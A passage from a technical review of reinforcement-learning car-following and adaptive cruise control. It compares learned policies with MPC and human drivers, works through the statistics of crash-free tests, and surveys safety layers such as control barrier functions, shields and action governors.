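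Next, the researchers moved both controllers to the detailed Prius simulation and had them follow a car at constant speed. The results were again similar for starting speeds up to 15 m/s. When the Prius started at 25 m/s behind a car doing 30 m/s, it reached its power limit, which neither controller accounted for. MPC's command then jumped sharply about 10 s into the run. The jump disappeared when the researchers removed the 0.2 s control delay from the simulation.

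Finally, the lead car followed three standard US driving schedules:

| Schedule | Controller | Spacing error | Largest jerk | Cost of MPC relative to learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway (HWFET) | Learned policy | −0.9 to 0.7 m | 2.8 m/s³ | |
| | MPC | −0.6 to 0.6 m | 13.7 m/s³ | +52.2% |
| City (FTP-75) | Learned policy | −1.3 to 7.4 m | 13.7 m/s³ | |
| | MPC | −0.8 to 1.4 m | 24.0 m/s³ | +7.5% |
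| Aggressive (US06) | Learned policy | −2.2 to 27.2 m | 22.6 m/s³ | |
| | MPC | −1.2 to 21.8 m | 31.3 m/s³ | +22.2% |

The learned policy had a lower cost than MPC on every schedule because it drove more smoothly. On the highway schedule, its largest jerk was about a fifth of MPC's. But MPC stayed closer to the desired gap on every schedule, both when it was too close and when it was too far back. The ranking therefore depends on the equal weights in the cost function, and a designer who cared more about spacing might have preferred MPC.

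Lin and colleagues conclude that the learned policy handles large modelling errors better. Their evidence supports this for one policy and a basic form of MPC, and they acknowledge that more robust forms exist. An engineer who knew about the 0.2 s delay could have included it in MPC's model. The policy could also have been trained with the delay, which their earlier kinematic study had shown to help.

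No crash count is reported for these runs, and the spacing errors alone don't show whether a collision occurred. On the aggressive schedule, the learned policy was at one point 2.2 m closer than it should have been. That error hardly matters when the desired gap is 30 m, but it would mean a collision if the cars had just stopped and the desired gap was the 2 m standstill distance (own calculation).

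### Human drivers as the reference

Zhu and colleagues compared their policy with the human drivers in their recordings. They trained it on 938 of the 1,341 car-following events and tested it on the other 403. The policy went through the training events 60 times, and they kept the version with the highest average reward on the test events. Using the test events to choose the version makes the test slightly less independent than it looks, although the policy scored about the same on both sets.

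The policy's average reward levelled off at about 0.64 per step. The headway reward alone can reach 0.66, so the policy was close to the ideal headway nearly all the time and received almost no penalties. Compared with the recorded drivers:

- The time to collision fell below 5 s at some point in about 8 per cent of the policy's events, against nearly 35 per cent of the drivers' events.
- The policy kept its headway between 1 and 2 s, while the drivers' headways ranged from 0 to 6 s.
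- The policy's jerk stayed between −5 and 5 m/s³, while the drivers' jerk ranged from −10 to 10 m/s³.

These differences are large, but all three measures are terms in the policy's reward. The drivers were not trying to hold a headway of 1.26 s, and some may have been leaving room for a lane change or watching traffic several cars ahead. The comparison shows that training produced the behavior the reward specified. Showing that the policy is safer than a human driver would require a measure outside the reward, such as the outcome when the lead car brakes hard.

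Measurement noise also complicates the jerk comparison. Kumar and colleagues point out that jerk calculated from recorded positions includes this noise, so real drivers may be smoother than the data suggest. A simulated car's jerk does not include it. Zhu and colleagues used a cleaned version of the recordings, which reduces the noise but may not remove it. Their reward also does little to discourage jerk, because its penalty, the squared jerk divided by 3,600, is only 0.007 at 5 m/s³ (own calculation). Liu and colleagues cite a later benchmark, FollowNet, in which the model gave a poor ride on several other sets of recordings.

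Replaying recorded traffic also limits the test, because the lead car repeats its recorded speeds whatever the ego car does. In reality, a driver with another car close behind may speed up, change lanes or tap the brakes, and a driver in the next lane may move into a gap that the policy leaves open. Both cars also had to stay in the same lane for more than 15 s, which makes the test easier by excluding the moments when a car cuts in or when the lead car moves away and reveals a slower one.

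Every event can also be completed without a crash, because the recorded driver did so with accelerations between −3 and 3 m/s², the same limits the policy has. A policy that repeated the driver's accelerations would have kept the same gap, so avoiding a crash in such a test is a minimum requirement.

### Results since 2023

Selvaraj, Hegde and colleagues (2023), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Efficient, Safe and Comfortable Driving*, trained a DDPG policy in a more realistic simulation, with detailed vehicle dynamics, simulated radar and camera sensors, and roads with varying grip. While the lead car was changing speed, the policy's headway was above the desired range less than 40 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for the conventional controllers.

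Part of this advantage may come from better information. The policy receives the lead car's acceleration by radio and an estimate of the road's friction, which an ordinary ACC system does not have. Selvaraj and colleagues also report that their policy coped with all the conditions they tried, and they credit varied training. Such training could plausibly improve the poor cut-in results of Lin and colleagues, whose training covered only a narrow range of starting conditions. But Selvaraj and colleagues' policy can brake at no more than 2 m/s², so it can't handle emergency stops.

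*Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow* compares the learned policy with the Intelligent Driver Model instead of a recorded human driver. The model is a formula that calculates a driver's acceleration from the speed, the gap and the speed difference. Switching all the simulated cars from this formula to the learned policy raised road capacity by about 7.5 per cent. Fuel efficiency improved by about 29 per cent above 50 km/h and about 2 per cent below it. The policy was trained with fuel efficiency in its reward, while the formula does not include it, so the fuel comparison also favours the policy.

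#### City traffic and a scripted emergency

Kumar and colleagues took 158 pairs of cars from drone recordings of one junction in central Athens during one morning rush hour. They trained on 95 of the recorded lead cars and 200 simulated ones, and tested on the other 63 recorded ones. Neither of their two algorithms, DDPG and soft actor-critic, caused a crash. Both kept a time to collision similar to human drivers' while following more closely.

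DDPG's average jerk was 0.63 m/s³, against 3.25 m/s³ for soft actor-critic. Kumar and colleagues also report figures of 9.52 per cent for DDPG, 30.16 per cent for soft actor-critic and 31.75 per cent for human drivers, which they describe as the share of time with jerk below the comfort limit of 1.5 m/s³. These percentages match 6, 19 and 20 out of 63 (own calculation), so they are probably the shares of test runs that exceeded the limit. That reading would agree with the other results, whereas the stated definition would make DDPG the least comfortable of the three.

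Because the recordings contain few emergencies, Kumar and colleagues also scripted a 200 s run in which the lead car brakes to a stop twice, first at 6 m/s² and then at 5 m/s². The ego car could brake at up to 4 m/s². Both policies stopped about 2 m behind the lead car.

This is a better test than ordinary traffic, but it is easier than the braking figures suggest. The lead car is travelling at about 12.5 m/s when it first brakes. At that speed the policy's desired gap is 20.8 m, and the ego car needs only 6.5 m more than the lead car to stop. A car at the desired gap could start braking 1.1 s after the lead car does and still avoid a collision (own calculation), and the simulated car responds within 0.04 s.

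The braking may not have come from the policy. If the separate full-braking rule was active in the scripted run, it would have taken over about 0.1 s after the lead car began to brake (own calculation).

Another 128 simulated runs tested whether the policies obeyed traffic lights at different arrival times and speeds, and neither policy ran a red light. The researchers placed the lead car beyond the stop line in every run to keep it from affecting the result, so these runs provide no evidence about car following.

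#### A policy moved to another road

Liu and colleagues provide the clearest test of what happens to a trained policy on an unfamiliar road. They trained several versions on the congested Interstate 80 recordings:

- a baseline modelled on the policy of Zhu and colleagues
- a version with their adaptive headway threshold
- a version with the threshold and an adaptive limit on how hard the car may accelerate or brake, which they call jerk suppression

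None of them crashed in the Interstate 80 test events. The version with both additions gave the smoothest ride, with an average jerk of 0.57 m/s³ compared with 0.63 m/s³ for the baseline, and it followed slightly more closely. On this evidence, it improved comfort without reducing safety.

The same policies were then tested on 1,881 events from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. Each event lasts 15 s, for a total of about 7.8 hours of driving.

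| Version | Average crashes in 1,881 events | One crash per (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15 | 31 minutes |
| Adaptive headway | 8.5 | 55 minutes |
| Adaptive headway and jerk suppression | 43.25 | 11 minutes |

The version that drove most smoothly on the familiar road was by far the most dangerous on the unfamiliar one. Liu and colleagues describe the increase as slight, but it is a fivefold rise over the version without jerk suppression. They attribute it to the restriction on acceleration, which they say slows the response in an emergency. The first test could not reveal this conflict between comfort and safety because congested traffic rarely required a fast response.

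Liu and colleagues say they trained five policies of each kind, but five whole numbers cannot average 8.5 or 43.25, so the table must leave out some runs or count them differently. The exact averages are therefore somewhat uncertain, but the difference between the versions is too large for this discrepancy to explain.

A harder version of the Interstate 80 test widened the range of the lead car's speeds. With a range 50 per cent wider, the baseline had up to 2.4 crashes per policy and the version with an adaptive headway had none. With a range 90 per cent wider, the worst results were 47.2 crashes for the baseline and 46.0 for the adaptive version, both more than a tenth of the test events. Some of these crashes may have been unavoidable, because larger changes of speed can require more braking than the policies' limit of 3 m/s².

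#### A comparison with MPC on motorway recordings

Tayab, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Objective Adaptive Car-Following Framework for Autonomous Connected Vehicles*, trained a DDPG policy directly on highD, using 12,541 events. They compared it with MPC and with the recorded drivers:

| | Learned policy | MPC | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to collision | 8.45 s | 5.67 s | 6.12 s |
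| Time within the desired headway range | 89.2% | 76.5% | |
| Average jerk | 0.12 m/s³ | 0.18 m/s³ | 0.34 m/s³ |

The learned policy had no crashes in testing. In one example, when the lead car braked suddenly, the policy's time to collision stayed above 5 s while MPC's fell below 2 s. Tayab and colleagues do not give the lead car's deceleration, so it is unclear how severe the example was.

Three features of the comparison favour the learned policy. First, MPC plans only 2 s ahead, which is shorter than the horizons that failed in the tests by Lin and colleagues. The effect may be milder here because the cost function uses squared penalties, but a longer horizon would have made the comparison fairer. Second, MPC has limits on speed and acceleration but none on the gap, so it lacks its main safety advantage. Third, the learned policy has a backup that brakes at 3 m/s² whenever the gap falls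 below a calculated safe distance. Tayab and colleagues report that the backup intervened in 2.14 per cent of cases. If a case is one time step, that is 77 s of full braking in every hour of driving (own calculation). The absence of crashes therefore reflects the combined performance of the policy and its backup.

Average time to collision is also a weak measure of safety, because a controller can raise it by driving more cautiously in easy traffic while remaining just as exposed in the rare dangerous moments. Some of the other figures are inconsistent. Tayab and colleagues report a fuel saving over MPC of 5.4 per cent in one place and 12 per cent in another, while their consumption figures of 5.8 and 6.3 litres per 100 km imply about 8 per cent (own calculation).

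### How much a crash-free test proves

A test without crashes is compatible with a crash rate above zero. Suppose that a policy has a probability p of crashing in each trial and that the trials are independent. The probability of no crash in n trials is:

- (1 − p)ⁿ

The upper limit on the crash rate p, with 95 per cent confidence, is the value that makes the probability of a clean record 5 per cent. For large n, this limit is −ln(0.05) / n, or about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

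| Test without a crash | Trials | Upper limit on crash rate (own calculation) | Type of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 63 | 4.8% | One city junction |
| Liu and colleagues, Interstate 80 | about 400 | 0.75% | Congested motorway |
| Tayab and colleagues | 1,881 or 3,762 | 0.16% or 0.08% | German motorways |

The last row has two values because Tayab and colleagues describe the test set as 15 per cent of their events in one place and 30 per cent in another.

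Even the strongest of these results covers little driving time. If each event lasts 15 s, 3,762 events add up to about 16 hours. Sixteen hours without a crash can't rule out a crash rate of about one every 5 hours (own calculation).

The baseline of Liu and colleagues shows that this is a practical concern. It had no crashes on Interstate 80, which gives an upper limit of 0.75 per cent for its crash rate there, but its crash rate on the German motorways was 0.8 per cent. A single policy with that crash rate would have about a 4 per cent chance of completing 400 independent events without a crash (own calculation). Testing more policies on the same 400 events adds less evidence than it seems to, because they all face the same lead cars.

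The events are not fully independent either. Cars recorded on the same stretch of road within a few minutes of each other often slow down in the same wave of traffic. This reduces the effective number of trials and raises the true upper limit.

The sample of emergencies is far smaller, since the scripted run by Kumar and colleagues contains only two hard stops. Even if these count as independent trials, the upper limit on the crash rate in such stops is 78 per cent. To show with the same confidence that a policy crashes in fewer than one in a thousand emergencies, researchers would need to test it in about 3,000 different emergencies without a crash (own calculation).

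The limit also applies only to traffic like that in the test. *Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios* (2026) shows this in a study of junctions, comparing MPC with a combination of MPC and reinforcement learning at three levels of difficulty. The other cars take no action to avoid a collision, and some crashes are difficult or impossible to prevent.

| Difficulty | Crashes, MPC with learning | Crashes, MPC alone |
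|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5.2% | 10.5% |
| Moderate | 17.2% | 22.3% |
| Hard | 32.2% | 36.4% |

The combination did better at every level, but the crash rate depended much more on the level than on the controller. The same controller crashed in 5 or 32 per cent of trials, depending on the level. Readers can likewise learn little about a controller from a crash rate of zero in ordinary traffic unless they know how severe the test was.

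### Noise, false readings and unfamiliar traffic

Most of the car-following tests above give the policy exact measurements. Measurement noise would affect comfort first. If the standard gap-holding formula has a gain of 1 per second on the speed difference, and the measured speed difference has a random error of about 0.3 m/s, the command varies by about 0.3 m/s² from one step to the next even in steady traffic. With ten new commands per second, this produces a typical jerk of about 4 m/s³ before the car's lag smooths it out (own calculation). An average jerk of 0.12 m/s³ in a noise-free simulation therefore doesn't predict how smoothly a real car would ride. Tayab and colleagues name sensor noise and actuator delay as obstacles to using their policy on the road, and plan to add noise during training.

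Hamze, Houshmand and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks*, simulate motorway driving with lane changes, in which the surrounding vehicles react to the truck. They add random errors to the measured position, speed and acceleration of these vehicles. Speed errors matter more the further ahead a controller plans, because an error of 0.5 m/s becomes a position error of 1.5 m after 3 s. Their model predictive controller therefore increases its safety distance in proportion to the expected error.

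The learned part of this system estimates the cost beyond the end of MPC's short plan. This addresses the weakness that made short horizons fail in the tests by Lin and colleagues, while MPC keeps its explicit safety constraints. The combination had no collisions and a lower cost than MPC or reinforcement learning alone.

*Shift & Drift* (2026) tests complete driving planners, which control steering as well as speed, by adding noise to how the vehicle carries out their commands. Most planners performed about equally well without noise, but their scores differed clearly with it. A planner trained by reinforcement learning held up better than those trained to imitate human drivers, although high noise still lowered scores by up to 20 to 30 points. The researchers suggest that random exploration during training teaches a policy to recover from unintended states. Lin and colleagues also added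 random noise to their policy's commands during training, which may be one reason it tolerated delays, but they did not test this.

*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) examines driving policies trained to withstand deliberate attacks on their observations. When the researchers added small random errors instead, one method's actions shifted by no more than 0.15, while another's sometimes shifted by more than 0.2. They conclude that the second method's resistance to attacks does not carry over well to random noise.

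Deliberate attacks are harder to filter out than noise. Ben Othmane, Konapalli and Mareedu (2026), in *Extending Adaptive Cruise Control with Machine Learning Intrusion Detection Systems*, study a conventional ACC controller that receives false readings of its own speed. The controller uses a Kalman filter, which combines each new reading with a prediction:

- new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction)

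The gain K is between 0 and 1. Random errors tend to cancel out over time, but a constant false reading keeps pulling the estimate towards it. With K = 0.2, the estimate covers 89 per cent of the distance to the false value in ten steps if the prediction is always the previous estimate (own calculation). Ben Othmane and colleagues prove that the filter protects the controller only from false readings up to a certain size. In earlier simulations, a false speed of 90 km/h consistently led to a collision, while 60 km/h did not.

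A learned policy that relies on the same speed reading has a similar weakness, although the controller in that study is not a neural network. If a policy aims for a headway of 1.26 s and its speedometer shows 20 m/s when the car is doing 30 m/s, it would settle at a gap of about 25 m, which is a true headway of only 0.84 s (own calculation). If the policy were still training, its reward would not reveal the error, because the reward would use the same false speed.

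A policy can fail in unfamiliar traffic even when its measurements are exact. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) trains policies for groups of cars that share a road. The researchers trained ten policies with each of three safety rewards, one of which penalized low time to collision. The best reward produced clearly safer policies on familiar roads, but every policy collided on a map that none of them had trained on. The researchers concluded that training alone does not make policies safe on new roads, and they added a filter that checks each command while the cars are driving.

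## Safety layers that override the learned policy

A safety layer checks each command from the policy before it reaches the car and replaces any that could lead to a safety violation. The policy can then optimise headway and comfort while the layer enforces safety. The layer is usually a formula or a small optimisation problem, which engineers can analyse far more easily than a neural network.

The full-braking rules that Zhu, Kumar, Tayab and their colleagues added to their policies are simple safety layers. More careful designs derive the rule from a vehicle model and come with a proof that the car stays safe as long as the model is right. Such a layer has to look ahead, because a car can still have a clear gap and already be in the losing set, where it can no longer be sure of avoiding a collision. The layer accepts a command only if the car could still avoid a collision after following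 that command until the next check.

### One override worked out

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, give a rule for overriding the policy in a car that rechecks its surroundings within a fixed time. If the car would still be moving at the next check, the rule requires a gap equivalent to the minimum gap from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, with the time between checks as the response time and the policy's command as the acceleration during that time. If the gap is too short for that command, the ego car must brake at least as hard as its brakes are guaranteed to allow. Prebet and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the car ahead, however long the trip, provided that it starts in a state where braking can prevent a crash.

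Suppose both cars travel at 25 m/s with a gap of 38 m. The ego car can brake at 5 m/s², the lead car at 8 m/s², and the layer checks every 0.5 s (own calculation):

- The ego car needs 62.5 m to stop and the lead car 39.1 m, so 23.4 m of the gap must stay in reserve.
- This leaves 14.6 m for the time until the next check.
- At a steady speed, the ego car uses 12.5 m of that.
- Accelerating uses more, because the car covers more ground and then needs longer to stop. The largest acceleration that fits is about 0.8 m/s².

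The safety layer leaves an acceleration command of 0.5 m/s² from the policy unchanged, but it can reduce a command of 1.5 m/s² to 0.8 m/s² or apply the brakes instead.

The acceleration limit falls as the gap closes and reaches zero at 35.9 m, a headway of 1.44 s. At 1.26 s, the headway that Zhu's reward favours, the car would have to brake at 1.7 m/s² or more (own calculation). The layer would therefore repeatedly stop a policy trained on that reward from closing the gap, and would determine the headway in steady traffic.

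### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function measures how far the car is from the edge of a safe set. The safety layer limits how fast this margin can shrink, and the limit tightens as the margin gets smaller. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada, 2014) introduced the method using a conventional cruise controller and a lead car moving at constant speed.

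Their safe set comes from a driving rule called "half the speedometer", which requires a gap in metres of at least half the speed in km/h. This is a time headway of 1.8 s, so the margin is:

- m = gap − 1.8 × ego speed

With w for the lead speed minus the ego speed and a for the ego car's acceleration, the margin changes at the rate w − 1.8 × a. The layer requires this rate to be at least −α × m, where α is a positive constant. Ames and colleagues used a more general condition, but this simple version is now common. Solving for the acceleration gives:

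- a ≤ (w + α × m) / 1.8

The nearest allowed command is the policy's own command or this limit, whichever is lower. If the ego car travels at 30 m/s, 60 m behind a car at 25 m/s, the margin is 6 m. With α = 0.5 per second, the limit is −1.1 m/s², so the layer makes the car brake even if the policy commands a constant speed (own calculation).

The limit is the same formula as the gap-holding controller that Theodosis and colleagues analysed, with a headway of 1.8 s and a gain of 1/1.8 on the speed difference. This layer therefore allows any action more cautious than that of a conventional cruise controller.

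The original version computes the wheel force at each moment by solving a small optimisation problem, called a quadratic program, rather than by correcting a learned policy. The safe distance is a hard constraint and the driver's set speed is a soft one, so the controller departs from the set speed when the two conflict.

#### When the barrier asks for too much braking

Ames and colleagues also wanted to keep braking within a comfortable limit, for example 0.3 g, or 2.9 m/s². At the edge of the safe set, where the margin is zero, the required braking is the closing speed divided by 1.8 s. The 0.3 g limit is enough for closing speeds up to 5.3 m/s. At 10 m/s, the barrier requires 5.6 m/s² (own calculation), so no command satisfies both the barrier and the comfort limit.

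The remedy is to shrink the safe set until the available brakes can keep the car inside it from every state it contains. *Supplemental material for "Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs"* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) derives barriers of this kind for cruise control. With braking of 0.3 g and a lead car at constant speed, the car needs 3.8 m beyond the 1.8 s headway when it closes at 10 m/s, and 37 m beyond it at 20 m/s (own calculation).

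*Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (2024) instead changes how fast the margin may shrink, and also demonstrates this on cruise control. In the simple version above, this means lowering α. Suppose a car is closing at 10 m/s and its policy would hold that speed. With α = 2, the layer starts braking when 5 m of margin is left, and braking peaks at 3.4 m/s². With α = 0.2, it starts at 50 m and peaks at 1.1 m/s² (own calculation). A lower α makes braking gentler for a car that approaches from far away, but not for one that has no margin left when the lead car suddenly slows.

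#### Unknown drag

A barrier also needs a vehicle model, and the model's parameters may be wrong. A robust barrier assumes the worst value in a known range. Kamaldar (2026), in *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty*, points out that this makes a car brake earlier than necessary and, if the range is wide, may leave no permitted command even though a safe one exists. Learning the parameters while driving reduces this caution, but an estimate can be wrong when the car is close to the edge of the safe set.

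Kamaldar's method links the estimate to the barrier through an "energy" with three parts. One part grows without limit as the margin approaches zero, another measures how far the car is from its goal, and the third measures the error in the estimated parameters. The update rule uses prediction errors and the slope of the barrier, so when the margin is small, it gives the most weight to the parameters that matter for safety.

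Kamaldar proves that the car stays in the safe set if the unknown parameters are constant and within a known bound, even when the measured acceleration has bounded errors. The method permits every command that the robust barrier permits, and sometimes more. In simulations that included cruise control with unknown drag, the method used nearly as much of the safe set as a controller with the exact model.

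Unknown drag is easy to handle because drag helps the car slow down. The 2016 supplement leaves it out for that reason, and a barrier that assumes no drag is cautious but safe. Weak brakes or a slippery road would be harder to handle, since a wrong estimate could overstate how hard the car can brake. *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (2023) covers cruise control under changing road conditions and noise, using barriers that vary over time.

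### The robust action governor

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Action Governor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) treats the lead car as an opponent. The policy aims for a headway of 1.5 s and must keep it between 1 and 2 s. The ego car can accelerate or brake at up to 3 m/s², and the lead car can have any acceleration within ±1.5 m/s². Each time step lasts 0.5 s.

Before training, the researchers work backwards from the states outside the permitted band:

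- First they find the states where, whatever the ego car does, some move by the lead car forces a violation within one step.
- Then they find the states from which the lead car can force the ego car into that first group, and so on for ten steps.
- The remaining states form the safe set.

While the car drives, the governor looks for a command that keeps the next state in the safe set for every permitted move of the lead car and is as close as possible to the policy's command. This takes about 30 ms, well within the 0.5 s step.

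The policy trained on 30 s segments of FTP-75, the US city driving schedule. It started from a controller that aimed for a headway of 2.5 s, so without the governor the violation rate was high at first, and occasional violations remained after training. With the governor, there were no violations during or after training in 20 repeated experiments, and the policy learned faster.

The early comparison is weaker evidence about danger than it seems. A car that follows at 2.5 s violates the upper limit of the band, but following too far back is a nuisance rather than a hazard. The violations that remained after training are better evidence that the governor helps.

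The guarantee also assumes that the lead car changes speed gently. Li and colleagues took the limit of 1.5 m/s² from the same driving schedule that they used for testing, so the test could not exceed it. The ten steps cover 5 s, which is enough for closing speeds up to about 10 m/s under the assumed limits (own calculation). At higher closing speeds, a violation could occur after those 5 s.

### Shields from a proved model

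Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, start from a computer-checked proof. Their model tracks the gap and the speed difference and gives the ego car three choices, which are to brake, accelerate or hold its speed relative to the lead car. The proof covers any controller that obeys these rules:

- The car may always brake.
- It may accelerate if, at the next check, the gap will still be long enough to brake safely.
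- It may hold its speed only when both cars travel at the same speed.

A program called ModelPlex turns the proved model into two checks. The controller monitor tests whether the model allows a command, and during training the learner chooses only among commands that pass. The model monitor tests whether the car's latest movement matches the model's equations. If it doesn't, the shield lifts its restrictions, because a command that is safe in a wrong model may not be safe in reality.

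Fulton and Platzer trained a Q-learning controller with and without the shield and tested it from 12,848 starting states, leaving out those where even full braking would fail. After 100,000 training steps, the results were (percentages are own calculation):

| | Crashed | Fell behind | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the shield | 0 | 12,375 (96.3%) | 473 (3.7%) |
| Without the shield | 10,492 (81.7%) | 2,284 (17.8%) | 72 (0.6%) |

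With the shield, the car never crashed, but it fell too far behind the lead car from almost every starting state. Fulton and Platzer write that the shielded controller fell behind less often than the unshielded one, but in their table it did so more than five times as often. The unshielded controller is also a weak comparison because it had barely improved after its first 1,000 training steps.

Part of the problem may be that the rule for accelerating squares the speed difference, so it treats a lead car that is pulling away like one that is getting closer. Suppose the gap is 5 m, the lead car is 10 m/s faster, both rates of acceleration are 5 m/s² and the checks are 0.1 s apart. Accelerating would be safe, but the rule requires a gap of about 9 m at the next check and the car will have only 6 m (own calculation). The shield also forbids holding speed, so the car has to brake while the lead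 car drives off. A proof that a shield prevents crashes therefore does not rule out unnecessary braking that makes the shield impractical.

In a second experiment, the gap suddenly shrank by 2 units in 5 per cent of steps, a disturbance the model does not include. Three to seven starts then led to a crash, depending on the length of training. With disturbances in half of the steps, 41 starts led to a crash. A version that tried to return to states the model describes reduced the number of crashes to 34.

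#### The same idea with a neural network

Prebet and colleagues applied this approach to a network trained in highway-env, a widely used driving simulator. They ran 1,000 tests in which the lead car braked hard and the ego car could brake no harder than its guaranteed minimum. Every test started from a state where braking could still prevent a crash.

Without the safety layer, the network crashed in 99.6 per cent of the runs. The other cars in the simulator rarely brake hard, so the network had little chance to learn how to respond when they do. With the safety layer, it never crashed, and its average reward rose from 5.44 to 16.47. In ordinary simulated traffic, the safety layer did not reduce the reward.

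An override can replace an unsafe command with braking or with the network's next most likely command that is safe. The second kind held a steady speed in 6.3 per cent of steps and the first never did, but both earned the same reward in the braking test.

### Shields that change with experience

A shield designed before training has to be simple enough to prove and cautious enough for every situation, which can hold back a policy that has become better than the shield. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, therefore update the shield during training. Their method, REVEL, combines a neural network with a shield made of a few linear formulas, and repeats three steps:

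- It copies the current shield into a network.
- It trains the network by reinforcement learning, while the shield takes over whenever the network's command could lead outside the region proved safe.
- It fits a new set of linear formulas to the improved driving, allowing only formulas that it can prove safe.

The computer has to prove only the simple formulas safe, which matters because the verification tools available at the time could not check even one of the networks within half an hour.

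Anderson and colleagues counted safety violations per training run on a cruise-control task where the lead car can accelerate or brake at any time. DDPG with a penalty for violations averaged 4, while constrained policy optimisation, which limits the expected number of violations, averaged 673. That limit did not protect the car during training. REVEL is proven to avoid violations under its worst-case model.

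In an example drive, the car with a fixed shield slowed down first. The DDPG and constrained policies slowed too late and crashed. REVEL closed the gap faster than the fixed shield and still stopped in time. Updating REVEL's shield took about 5 per cent of the training time on this task, because the safety condition is simple, but more than 70 per cent on most of the other nine tasks.

REVEL improves the shield's driving but keeps the same worst-case model throughout. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that makes its model more precise while the vehicle moves. In one example, a train must stop before a given point, but exactly how its brakes respond to commands is unknown. The shield starts with a pessimistic bound on the braking and tightens it as measurements come in.

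For a car, the same idea would greatly reduce the gap needed. Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, the lead car can brake at 8 m/s² and the layer checks every 0.1 s. If all that is known about the ego car is that it can brake at 4 m/s² or more, it needs a gap of 59 m. If measurements show that it can brake at 7 m/s², it needs only 11 m (own calculation).

Measurements are noisy, so each new bound has a small chance of being wrong. The designer limits the total risk, for example to one in a thousand, and each new bound uses up part of that allowance. The system must also choose which measurements to combine before it reads their values, because it could otherwise choose only those that give a favorable bound.

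Feng's four case studies, none of which involves car following, show how a fixed shield can reduce a policy's return. In the study of a train that repeatedly crosses a hill, the unshielded policy had a return of 8.3 and crashed about 111 times during training. The return was 7.0 with the adaptive shield and 5.5 with a fixed shield, and neither had any crashes. Shielding added at most 15 per cent to the computing time.

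An adaptive shield for road grip would have to handle sudden changes. A patch of ice can halve a car's braking within a few metres, after the shield has already adapted to good grip. The train does not pose this problem, because its brakes respond in the same way throughout and the slope of its track changes gradually.

### When the assumptions are wrong

The worked example shows how quickly a guarantee can fail. The layer allowed the car to accelerate at 0.8 m/s² because that left just enough room to stop. Suppose the lead car then brakes as hard as it can, and one of the layer's assumptions is wrong (own calculation):

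| Difference from the assumptions | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| The ego car brakes at 4 m/s² instead of 5 m/s² | 41 km/h |
| The brakes respond 0.2 s late | 28 km/h |
| The lead car brakes at 9 m/s² instead of 8 m/s² | 24 km/h |
| The gap is 2 m shorter than measured | 16 km/h |

A designer can allow for each of these errors with a longer gap, but the layer then intervenes more often. The layer also can't prevent a crash when another car cuts in and leaves a gap too short for braking to avoid one, and the proofs exclude starting from such a gap.

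Sensing is especially difficult for policies that work from camera images. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends verified exploration to policies with visual inputs. A shield for such a policy still needs distances and speeds, so it is only as reliable as the software that extracts them from the image.

The meaning of a command can differ between the model and the car. Prebet and colleagues found that the "brake" command for the simulator's supplied agents only lowers the target speed by 5 m/s. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would therefore respond by accelerating to 15 m/s. A safety layer that relied on this command in an emergency could cause a crash. They switched to commands that set the acceleration directly and trained a new network.

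They also had to weaken the model monitor. The simulator differed from the proved model so often that a strict monitor would have switched the shield off in most states. The weaker version checks only whether the car is in the region the proof covers. With this change, the shield kept working and prevented every crash in the tests, but the proof no longer strictly applies to the simulator.

### What interventions cost

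An override can make the ride rough. If the policy asks for 1 m/s² and the layer reduces this to 0.8 m/s² within 0.1 s, the jerk is −2 m/s³. If the layer instead brakes at 5 m/s² over the same interval, the jerk is −60 m/s³ (own calculation). Layers that choose the nearest safe command, such as barriers and the action governor, should therefore be more comfortable than those that simply brake. The cruise-control experiments above measured rewards, crashes and violations but not jerk, so they do not show how large the difference is in practice.

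Repeated interventions are a bigger problem than single ones. If the policy is trained to keep a shorter gap than the layer allows, it closes in, the layer brakes, the gap opens and the cycle repeats. A designer can avoid most of this by setting the policy's target headway no shorter than the layer's minimum. With the braking limits in the worked example, a target of 1.5 s is just long enough at 25 m/s but too short at 30 m/s, where the minimum is 1.63 s (own calculation).

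A policy trained with a safety layer in place may learn to avoid interventions, as advocates of these layers argue it will, but this depends on how training rewards corrected commands. In the action governor's training, the policy receives the reward for the corrected command as if it had chosen that command itself. Li and colleagues hide the correction so that the policy explores all commands. But an unsafe command then earns the same reward as the safe one that replaces it, so training does not discourage the policy from choosing it. Subtracting a small penalty from the reward for each correction would discourage these unsafe choices.

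The evidence from REVEL is more encouraging, though indirect. On a task with an obstacle, the path under a fixed shield bent sharply where the shield took over, while REVEL's path was smooth. Anderson and colleagues also argue that the network learns nothing useful while the shield is in control, so fewer interventions should improve learning.

More varied training can also reduce the need for a safety layer. Prebet and colleagues trained a second network with frequent emergency stops, and it completed 1,000 hard-braking runs without a shield or a crash. A verification tool then found thousands of other situations in which the network crashed.

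## Formal proofs about trained cruise controllers

Because a verification tool calculates with whole ranges of states instead of single ones, it can find failures that 1,000 test runs miss. If it finds none, that proves there are none for any state in the range. In an example from outside driving, Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind, and it flew 30,000 time steps without a crash. Their tool then found unsafe commands in large parts of the state space. The dangerous sequences of gusts were so rare in random wind that none had occurred in the test flights.

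### Reachability analysis step by step

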